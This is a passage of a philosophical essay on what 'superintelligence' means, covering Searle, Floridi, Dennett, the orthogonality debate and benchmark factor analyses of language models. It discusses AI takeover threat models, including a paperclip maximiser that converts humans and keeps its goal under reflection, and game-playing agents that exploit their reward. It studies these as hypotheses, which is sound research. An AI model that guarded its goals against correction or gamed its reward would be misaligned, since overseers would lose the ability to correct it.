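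Bostrom had dealt with this in an endnote, which *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reproduces. He thinks a machine could have "true intentionality", the property of being about something, as a thought can be about Paris. But he says his book doesn't depend on whether it could. He is right as far as danger is concerned. A heat-seeking missile doesn't want to hit the aircraft, in any sense that Searle would accept, but it still endangers the pilot. A much more capable machine that acted as if it wanted our resources would be dangerous for the same reason, even if it bore us no malice.

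Searle could reply that nothing acts so persistently and flexibly without real desires, but the Chinese room can't support that claim. He would be predicting that machines can't behave in certain ways, and the thought experiment assumes that the room behaves perfectly.

Searle's argument is stronger against the word "superintelligence" than against Bostrom's fears. If he is right about minds, a machine that outwitted everyone would be intelligent only in the way that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. *Letter from Hans Moravec*, the roboticist's reply to Searle in an earlier exchange, argues that we can view any machine as interacting parts, but that if a machine converses with insight, we can also usefully view it psychologically. We attribute thoughts and understanding to it because this helps us deal with it. Searle would say that usefulness to an observer doesn't make the thoughts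 real. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which finds much of his argument persuasive, observes that people treat computers as agents anyway.

Moravec's view seems close to how people already use the word "intelligence". A crow that bends a wire to reach food strikes most of us as intelligent, and we don't first settle whether its thoughts have meaning in Searle's sense. But we might well hesitate to say it understands what a hook is.

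### Floridi and intelligence as a way of succeeding

Searle's review also covered a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who called the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided" in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Both nevertheless hold that AI systems aren't intelligent. Floridi describes AI as a new form of agency without intelligence. He argues that it has succeeded by separating the ability to get something done from the need to be intelligent in doing it. A dishwasher, for example, gets plates clean without washing them the way people do.

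Floridi also stresses that we adapt the world to our machines. A dishwasher works because it cleans plates inside a sealed box, with racks that hold them in place. A robot washing dishes in an ordinary sink would have to be far more flexible. Many AI systems also succeed in surroundings that people have arranged to suit them, so we may be wrong to attribute their success to intelligence.

This is a good objection to calling a narrow system intelligent, but a functional account can accommodate it. Premise 1 requires success across a wide range of domains, and a machine that succeeds only in specially prepared surroundings doesn't have that. If a machine could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen, laboratory or courtroom and do better than the people who work there, Floridi could still say that it lacks intelligence, but he would seem to be denying only that it has understanding or experience.

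Dennett describes much the same separation between success and comprehension, which he calls "competence without comprehension", but draws a different lesson from it. Termites build elaborate mounds without any idea of what they are building, and Turing showed that a machine could do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett thinks comprehension consists of many competences combined, rather than a separate ingredient added later, so it comes in degrees. A child who can recite that 7 × 8 = 56 understands very little about multiplication, but understands much more once they can also work out 7 × 9 from it, notice a wrong answer, and explain the method to a friend.

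In the conversation that Brockman published, Dennett says that we are "robots made of robots made of robots", and that conscious AI is possible in principle. But he is scathing about the AI systems of 2019, and says their "paper-thin" human interface is deeply deceptive about what they understand. These views are consistent because sounding as if one understands is only one competence, and someone who thinks understanding consists of many should want to test the others before attributing it.

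Dennett's view fits premise 1 better than Floridi's. It also has an advantage over Searle's, because it explains how comprehension could develop gradually in children and in evolution. But on Dennett's view, the question "Does the machine understand?" has many partial answers. A system could have more of the relevant competences in chemistry than any human, but fewer in friendship than a ten-year-old.

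### Whether a mind without experience could be superintelligent

The philosopher David Pearce uses "full-spectrum superintelligence" for a mind that meets six requirements. It must bind what it senses into a single unified experience, have a self, be able to take other minds' perspectives, tell the important from the trivial, and reason within different states of consciousness, such as dreaming. The sixth requirement is the logical and pattern-matching ability that IQ tests measure. Pearce accepts that faster computers improve this ability, but thinks it much less clear that they help with the other five. He thinks a machine with no experience couldn't be fully superintelligent, because exploring conscious states is one of the things minds do.

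Brain disorders show how much a unified view of the world helps people. Those with a rare condition that stops them seeing motion may find it hard to pour a cup of tea, because the liquid looks frozen and then the cup has overflowed. This shows that people need to process motion, but not that the processing has to be conscious. Driverless taxis track moving traffic with cameras and other sensors, and few people think the taxis experience it.

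For each of Pearce's requirements, we can ask whether a machine that lacked the experience would behave any differently. If it would, the lack will show up as poor performance, which already counts against the machine on a functional account. An AI that can't take other people's perspectives, for example, will be bad at predicting what offends them. If the machine would behave exactly the same, Pearce is asking for something other than the capacity that most definitions of superintelligence describe.

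Knowledge of what experiences are like is harder for the functional account to handle. In one thought experiment, Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. A machine without experience could never learn this, though almost every sighted child knows it. If knowing what experiences are like is a cognitive domain, such a machine fails any definition that requires superiority in "all" domains, though it could still meet one that says "virtually all". Some philosophers think Mary gains only an ability, such as being able to imagine red. If so, a machine might be able to acquire something that works in the same way.

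Turing replied to an early version of the objection from experience. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied in 1950 that by this standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Since we can't do that, we follow the polite convention that everyone thinks. He suggested that a machine that could answer detailed questions about its sonnet deserved similar treatment. He thought we could decide whether a machine can think without solving the mystery of consciousness.

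Turing's reply is convincing for thinking but less so for feeling. We believe other people have feelings partly because of what they say, but also because they have brains like ours and share our evolutionary history. A machine that learned from billions of human sentences would probably talk about feelings whether or not it had any, so its conversation is weaker evidence of feeling than a person's. Its solutions to problems don't have this weakness, because a correct proof is correct whatever the machine learned from.

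So premise 1, amended to exclude lookup tables, reasonably describes one thing people ordinarily mean by "intelligence", though it leaves out other things that usually come with intelligence in humans. A writer who calls a machine superintelligent because of its performance isn't misusing the word, but the word alone doesn't show that the machine has any inner life.

### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

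The philosophers Müller and Cannon object to something else. They don't deny that machines could be intelligent. They argue that writers on AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses without noticing. They set out the usual argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

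Bostrom calls premise 2 the orthogonality thesis. His standard example is an extremely intelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns everything, including us, into paperclips.

Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true on a charitable reading, but that the two readings use different senses of "intelligence". Premise 1 is about general intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it. Bostrom uses this sense when he defines superintelligence as an intellect that outperforms us in virtually all domains of interest. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. When Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis in 2012, he said that by "intelligence" he meant roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. If the two premises use the word differently, the conclusion doesn't follow.

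Müller and Cannon then use the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If that sense is general intelligence, premise 2 looks doubtful. People sometimes decide on reflection that their goals are bad, and change them. An intellect that greatly exceeded ours should be able to do this too, so a machine given the goal of making paperclips might well realize that the goal isn't worth pursuing.

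If we choose instrumental intelligence instead, premise 1 looks doubtful. A chess program may be unbeatable, but it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it needs electricity, that its opponent has weaknesses away from the board, and that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. An adult playing chess with a small child widens the frame when she remembers that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and lets the child win. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

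They argue that a machine that can widen the frame far enough to threaten humanity should also be able to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. They illustrate this with a vastly improved Go program and a list of 14 thoughts it might have. The usual argument assumes that the program could have the first four, including that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, but not the other ten, such as that winning by superior play is more honourable than bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. They write that this line "seems to be arbitrary".

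They conclude that the standard argument doesn't establish a risk from superintelligence, not that AI is safe. A highly capable instrumental system could still do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Replies to the charge

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that the Go program could consider all those thoughts. But considering a thought doesn't mean accepting it, and greater intelligence can make a thought harder to accept. A clever agent is less likely than a foolish one to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program measures value only by games of Go won, then the thought that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, is false by that measure, and the program can reject it without having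 overlooked anything.

Häggström uses the paperclip machine to explain why reflection needn't change a goal. Suppose it wonders whether to give up paperclips and preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some criterion for deciding, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. So it asks which choice would lead to more of them:

E[paperclips | keep the goal] or E[paperclips | switch to ecosystems].

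Keeping the goal will almost always win, so the machine reflects and stays as it is.

Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI can read the machine's goal in its code and gives it an ultimatum. If the machine refuses to switch to preserving ecosystems, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the machine agrees, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, which would be the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The machine now expects more paperclips if it switches, so its original goal leads it to rewrite that goal.

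This reply shows that the usual argument can use a single sense of intelligence, provided the machine has a fixed final goal by which everything else is judged. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips, Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would never really have been to maximise paperclips. He concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable goals of this kind are possible. Chalmers likewise says it isn't obvious that every AI would keep its values separate from its reasoning, or that people do.

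Häggström also suggests that human flexibility about goals may be a sign of confusion rather than intelligence. We aren't sure what we want, so we keep trying different things. He says the closest human equivalent to the paperclip machine is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. This comparison seems to count against him. When an addict realizes that the drug isn't worth the harm it does him, we usually say he has gained some insight. He might only have discovered what he wanted all along, but he doesn't seem to have become more confused.

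Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* gives a better reply by separating what a system can do from what motivates it. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do, and might write the best ethics papers, without caring about any of it. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, so it is compatible with outstanding moral reasoning. On this reading, we can use general intelligence in both premises, which Müller and Cannon thought impossible.

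Müller and Cannon considered whether a system could have moral insight without moral motivation. They replied that this possibility would need its own defence, and that anyone who relied on it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. The first point is right, but the second seems wrong, because a machine that sees what is right and doesn't care has the combination of high intelligence and bad goals that the thesis allows.

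### Whether knowing what is right would change a machine's goals

Chalmers traces the disagreement to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On Hume's view, a system could be as intelligent and rational as we like and have any values at all, while on Kant's, a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion" that makes superintelligent systems "supermoral" too. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He also notes that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, in which case greater intelligence needn't bring more of that rationality.

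Häggström says that for intelligence to guarantee good behaviour, there must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and anyone who knows them must be compelled to act on them. He calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order, and admits that most of his reply to Müller and Cannon fails if it is true. He is sceptical about it, but thinks we should give it a probability strictly between zero and one, which would lower the risk from superintelligence without removing it.

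Even the Tall Order wouldn't guarantee that we survive. If the true morality is to maximise pleasure, a machine compelled to act on it might convert all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom discusses this possibility in his book and proposes a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and give up the rest of the accessible universe.

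Survey evidence only modestly supports the Tall Order. Dung reports that about 65 per cent of metaethics specialists in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements bring motivation with them. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. The survey can't settle who is right, but it shows that the combination isn't a safe assumption.

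Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't protect us even if it were true. Internalists accept that there could be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no motivation to follow it. They say that the professor doesn't sincerely make moral judgements, or lacks the right concepts. They would say the same of a machine that announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone. So internalism doesn't rule out such a machine and only affects how we describe it.

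Internalists might object that a machine which can't make genuine moral judgements lacks an ability, so it isn't superintelligent under the strictest definitions, which require superiority to humans in every domain. But the machine would be just as dangerous if they withheld the word.

Dung finds some evidence for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI in which the system gets a numerical reward for good results. Engineers can choose almost any reward, and a system can become very good at getting it. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever, with great skill, because this scores more than playing the game as intended. This is decent evidence for narrow systems, but Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real problems with just any reward. A trained system's goals also may not always match the reward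 that shaped it, though a mismatch wouldn't make those goals good.

However, there is some evidence from humans that intelligence and sensitivity to ethics are linked. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites research on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to ethical considerations and learning to respond to evidence may have a common root. If so, systems that become generally intelligent might usually become sensitive to ethics too. But people acquire both abilities as children who depend on others, and an AI may acquire its abilities very differently. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, warn against an unspoken assumption that better performance brings better morality.

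The truth may also lie between Hume and Kant. Häggström, following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, imagines a machine's goals moving through a space of possible goals as the machine reflects. The orthogonality thesis implies that the goals could settle almost anywhere, while the Tall Order implies that they would always settle in the same place. But there might be a moderate number of places where they could settle, some much better for us than others.

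The usual argument can be stated with one sense of intelligence throughout, so Müller and Cannon haven't shown that it must be invalid. They have shown that it must also assume that a machine could become better at reasoning about everything, including ethics, without acquiring better goals. That assumption is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the definition of "superintelligence".

### Whether wisdom belongs in the concept

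Bostrom's 1998 definition requires a superintelligence to surpass us in "general wisdom". If wisdom means having good aims, the definition conflicts with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would be unwise however clever it was, so it couldn't be a superintelligence. The definition and the thesis are compatible only if we understand wisdom as something such a machine could have.

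Parts of wisdom are cognitive abilities that we can test, such as judging what is relevant. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, points out that a machine would be useful only if it could tell relevant from irrelevant information quickly enough. A machine that could solve any soluble problem, but had to sift through everything first, might work out how to stop climate change long after it was too late. We can test for this ability because a system that lacks it will waste time on the wrong questions. We can also test how well a system judges the limits of its own knowledge. If it assigns a 70 per cent probability to each of 1,000 predictions, we can check whether about 700 come true.

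Wisdom also includes giving good advice about how to live. A machine might be outstanding at this without following any of the advice itself. Some people are like this, such as a marriage counsellor who has saved many marriages but ruined her own by ignoring the advice she gives. Most of us wouldn't call her wise, even if we might say that she gives wise advice.

The case for including wisdom is that it is part of what we admire in the most intelligent people, and that a definition covering practically every field shouldn't leave out the one we use to decide what to do with the others. A machine that could design any weapon but couldn't see why someone might choose not to would seem to lack something important.

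But it is hard to say what it would mean for a machine to be far wiser than any human. According to the draft chapter, it is plausible that superhuman wisdom would be useful, but writers give few specifics about what "better" means here. In chess, a machine can show that it is better than us by winning. If a machine gives advice that every wise person we know rejects, we may not be able to tell whether it is wiser than they are or mistaken. We could follow the advice and see what happens, but that may take decades, and people may still disagree about whether the results were good.

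It would be clearer to leave wisdom out of the definition and make separate claims about it. Others can check a claim that a machine judges relevance better than any expert, or that people who took its advice were glad they did. Whether the machine has good aims is a separate question. If we define "superintelligence" to include good aims, people who hear that a company has made one will conclude that it is benevolent, when the company has tested only its performance.

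### What performance lets us infer

The table shows how far someone who accepts a functional account can go from "This machine is superintelligent" to other conclusions about it.

| Conclusion | Does performance support it? | What else we would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| It can find solutions that people would miss | Yes, in the domains the definition covers | Whether its lead comes from better ideas or only from speed |
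| It could have a huge effect on the world | Yes | Whether it has access to the world, or people act on what it tells them |
| It understands what it says | Yes, if understanding means being able to explain, apply and correct ideas | For any further sense, how it is organised inside |
| It has experiences | No | Which physical systems are conscious |
| It can give good ethical advice | Yes, if the definition covers ethics | What standard the advice has to meet |
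| It has good aims | No | What its goals are, and whether they are stable |
| We can hold it responsible for its decisions | No | Whether it is the kind of agent that can take responsibility |

Chalmers needed only the inference from a system's performance to its effects. This is the safest inference, but it concerns what a system could do, which may differ from what it will do. He describes an AI that answers our questions but has no goals of its own. It might know how to end a war and never act on that knowledge. In the Brockman conversation, Dennett hopes we will build only "smart tools" like this and not "artificial colleagues", because a colleague has to be able to take responsibility for a decision. Chalmers doubts that people will build only tools. Navigation software began by suggesting routes to drivers, and some cars now follow the routes themselves. He expects armies and financial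 firms to have even stronger reasons to let fast machines act directly.

The conclusion about aims is probably the one people are most tempted to draw without evidence. When we say that someone has good judgement, we usually mean both that she predicts correctly what will happen and that she cares about the right things. A functional account lets us expect a superintelligent machine to be very good at prediction, but anyone deciding whether to trust it with a decision also has to find out what it is trying to achieve.

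## What tests of AI systems show about a single scale

A single word for "far above human" suggests that a machine's abilities rise together. People who hear that a superintelligent machine has outdone every mathematician will expect it to outdo the lawyers too. When Chalmers stopped relying on the word "intelligence", he had to state such links between abilities as an explicit premise. Tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots, give some evidence of whether these links exist.

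### How factor analysis finds a common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even quite different ones. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explains this. Researchers now look for a similar pattern in AI by checking whether models that do well on one benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, also tend to do well on others.

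They begin with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. In the simplest version of the method, principal component analysis, they then look for the weights that make the weighted total differ as much as possible between models. If z₁ is a model's rescaled score on the first benchmark and v₁ is that benchmark's weight, the total for K benchmarks is

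G = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_K z_K,

where the squares of the weights add up to 1. The more of the variation between models G captures, the less we lose by replacing a model's whole row of scores with one number.

That share depends on how closely the benchmarks agree. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, and r isn't negative, G captures

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the variance. Four unrelated benchmarks (r = 0) give 25 per cent, which is no better than picking one of them. A correlation of 0.5 gives 62.5 per cent, and 0.9 gives 92.5. For people the figure is typically 40 to 60 per cent, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

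Factor analysis in the strict sense leaves out variance specific to one test, such as the effect of a badly worded question, and analyzes only the variance that the tests share. A factor usually accounts for a larger percentage of this shared variance than of the total, so we can't always compare percentages from different studies.

A common factor needn't be a single ability, either. Krakauer separates the statistical pattern from the claim that one mental capacity causes it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern could arise without one, if each test draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them. Rowing and swimming results, for example, might correlate because both need strong shoulders and good lungs, even if there is no single sporting ability.

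### What the studies found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* that three factors explained language models' test results better than one. They called these reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, which is roughly skill at predicting text. But the factors weren't independent. Kearns (2026), reviewing this work in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. Correlated factors can share a common factor, so the result doesn't rule out a general one.

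Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* and found one factor that was substantially related to scores on every benchmark. They also tried to group the benchmarks under abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They prefer to call the factor "achievement" because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to reason about new problems. Ruan and colleagues (2024) also found a dominant component in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* and labelled it "general capability".

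More recent work mostly agrees. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor among 156 models, but treats this partly as a fault in the tests, because ten benchmarks that all measure the same thing leave other abilities unmeasured. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes one large component and a much smaller second one.

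| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three related factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor, 66% of the variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | First component, about 80% |
| Kearns | A large sample from a public leaderboard | 19 | One factor with 72% of the shared variance, or two with 41% and 36% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90%, or 77% after allowing for release dates |
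| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | First component, about half |

Most of these figures are higher than the usual one for people, but some of the agreement between tests arises because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, just as older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies than younger ones. Krakauer therefore subtracted from each model's score the score expected for its release date. The first component still captured 77 per cent, so time explains only part of the agreement.

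Model size explains another part of the correlation between tasks, because bigger models tend to do better across tasks. Kearns suspects that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between the 19 tasks in Kearns's sample from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still fairly strong.

Kearns's other result concerns the scale used for scores. With raw percentages, one factor dominated. When Kearns replaced each score s with its log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), adjusted for guessing, two large factors appeared instead. On that scale, a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts for nearly twice as much as a rise from 50 to 60. Kearns's preferred model also includes the size of each system, and Kearns credits that model with removing the dominant factor. But rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same split, 41 and 37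 per cent, so the result seems to come mostly from the change of scale. Whether language models have one main ability or two may therefore depend partly on how we scale their scores.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from late 2024 and 2025. He accepts that four models can't confirm the change. When he adds models one by one to a growing sample, the first component's share never falls below 90 per cent. Models from the same short period are also more alike in overall ability, which lowers correlations even if nothing else has changed, just as height probably predicts scoring less well among professional basketball players than among the general public.

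He also removes the general factor. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks then turn negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But the calculation itself produces most of the negative correlation. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so removing the factor is close to subtracting each model's own average. A model above its average on one benchmark must then be below it on another, and if the five remainders vary equally, their average correlation is −1/4 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which is some evidence of two clusters of skill.

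### Why scores might rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs success at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers put in the work to improve each one.

People who hear "superintelligence" and expect AI to do well in an untested field are assuming that its successes come from a general ability, much as someone might assume that a school that wins at football, hockey and tennis has unusually athletic pupils. The school may instead have hired a good coach for each sport, and its wins alone wouldn't show which explanation is right. Athletic pupils would probably make a decent fencing team too, but if the school has only hired coaches, we need to know whether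 one of them teaches fencing.

Epoch's second component gives slight support to the contingent view. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, seems to have concentrated on such tasks, and the benefit didn't fully carry over to mathematics. The support is only slight because the component is borderline significant and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores. A stronger test would be whether the general component predicts results on an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

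### What the Capabilities Index assumes

Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI assumes that a model has a single capability level C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model at level 140 should score 50 per cent, a model at 150 about 73, and a model at 160 about 88. The curve flattens further up, so a rise from 190 to 200 would move the score only from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent. Epoch works out the models' levels and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together from the scores, so it can compare two models that have never taken the same test, provided other models' scores link their tests.

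Epoch sets its scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with Celsius temperatures, ratios between scores are meaningless, so a model at 165 isn't "10 per cent more capable" than one at 150. Differences are meant to be meaningful, since in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The subtraction version of Chalmers's AI++ requires this, because it compares the gap between AI and humans with the gap between humans and mice. But nobody has scored a mouse on this scale, and its steps are equal only if the assumed curve is right.

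Epoch AI has decent grounds for using one number. It reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones, so a mathematics test predicts results in another field almost as well as it predicts results on a second mathematics test. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which general-purpose model is ahead, but specialised systems may get low scores however good they are in their own field. The index also mainly covers benchmarks that people already use and care about, where developers have most reason to improve. Epoch AI calls the method "an early attempt".

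### Jagged profiles

Even a perfect common factor wouldn't show that machines were equally far ahead of us at everything. Factor studies compare models with one another, whereas calling them superintelligent compares them with people. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in nursing, while the best human scores 50 in mathematics and 95 in nursing. The models' two sets of scores have a correlation of 1, so one number can rank them in both subjects. Yet all three are far better than the best human at mathematics and far worse at nursing.

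It is hard to put people on the same scale as AI models. Most people solve almost all of certain abstract visual puzzles but do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, and many models do the reverse. In August 2026, analysts who added human scores to a version of Epoch's index had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy to fit people and models on one scale. When they used four separate abilities instead, they could include those benchmarks and predict scores much better. However, they had only 6 per cent of the possible scores and needed strong assumptions to get a stable answer, so four may not be the right number.

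*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, avoids the problem by assessing a system domain by domain. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and take their domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. As Krakauer explains, the theory puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. The resulting capability profile shows weaknesses that an average would hide. The list of domains is human-centred, as Dennett would point out, but that matters less when the aim is to compare a machine with a person.

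Results from late 2026 are uneven, though they don't all show what they seem to.

| Test | Task | Result | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Extremely hard mathematics | GPT-6 Astra, 97.6% | None usually given |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in dozens of subjects | GPT-6 Astra, 57.2% | None usually given |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar interactive puzzles | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% | People can solve all of them |
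| Humanity's First Exam | Simple questions about text and pictures | Best five models, 96–98% on single tries | Chosen to be easy for people, but no measured score |
| GDPx | Professional and research work in eleven fields | Best model, 12% | None usually given |

The lowest score isn't necessarily the worst performance, because a percentage depends as much on how hard the questions are as on how good the system is. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) set out to make the tasks hard, and chose fields such as chip design, materials science and law because they expect AI to earn the most there. Twelve per cent might be far better than any individual could manage across all eleven fields. Unless we know how people do on the same test, these scores can't show that a system is better than people in one field and worse in another.

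ARC-AGI-3 does have a human baseline, but another difficulty is that a model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, software that lets it carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods of managing what the model remembers, so a large weakness almost disappeared when the software changed. On a functional account, both scores are equally real, but they belong to different systems.

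*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses directly. It has 544 questions that people should find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four. The best five models nearly always got a single question right, but their scores dropped to between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent when they had to get all four tries at a family right.

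That drop is less serious than it sounds. A system that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get four questions in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). People also make mistakes on easy questions, and we don't know how many would answer all 544 correctly. The kind of error is more informative than the number. Across the 18 models in the study, 73 per cent of wrong answers involved seeing what was in a picture, which most sighted people do without effort. This gap seems to be closing, since Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months.

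GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, may be uneven in a different way. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judges it to be very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one reviewer's impression, supported by mostly negative feedback from other users, and not a measurement. If he is right, a model can get better at hard problems while getting worse at understanding what users want, and many benchmarks would miss the change because their tasks specify exactly what is required.

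### The case for strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think we should expect uneven abilities from minds built so differently from ours. They call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and AI's patterns "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence may be superhuman in one field and poor in another, or make a brilliant argument and then an error that hardly any person would make.

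Chilson and Schwitzgebel understand intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well in some and badly in others. To rank systems on one line, we would have to divide all these tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, and combine the results. They argue that any way of doing this is arbitrary. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another about as plausible will give a very different figure.

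They don't think human intelligence can be the standard either. People are good at learning languages but bad at holding many things in mind at once, and we would fail an equally fair test based on what dolphins do well. They also doubt that a single general ability underlies human performance. Seeing where objects are in a cluttered room takes sophisticated processing, but it isn't obvious that this is part of the same ability as solving verbal puzzles.

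Some image-recognition programs can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone alters the image in ways too small for people to see. If intelligence were a single quantity, this mistake might show that the program had very little of it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool us, too, and nobody concludes that we aren't intelligent. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine is good at anything else. They would drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

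Research on human intelligence partly answers the objection that a single scale depends on arbitrary weights. Krakauer cites findings that general factors from separately designed sets of tests correlate at above 0.95. So two reasonable formulas can rank people almost identically, because people who do well at one thing tend to do well at others. The weights matter only to the extent that abilities vary independently. Language models show the same pattern, though less strongly. Genewein and colleagues are comfortable treating machine intelligence as a continuum.

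But that reply works within a group of similar minds, whereas "superintelligence" requires comparing people with language models. How the two compare varies greatly from one ability to another, as the visual puzzles and science questions show. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore strongest against a scale that includes both.

Their argument doesn't count against every definition of the word. Yudkowsky's, for example, requires a system to outperform humans or perform as well as possible in every cognitive domain, and we can check that one domain at a time without combining the results into a single score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that such a system is unlikely, because people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines work differently from brains. This forecast is fairly speculative, because a different design makes different weaknesses likely, but developers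 may still be able to find and fix them.

### A worked example with weights

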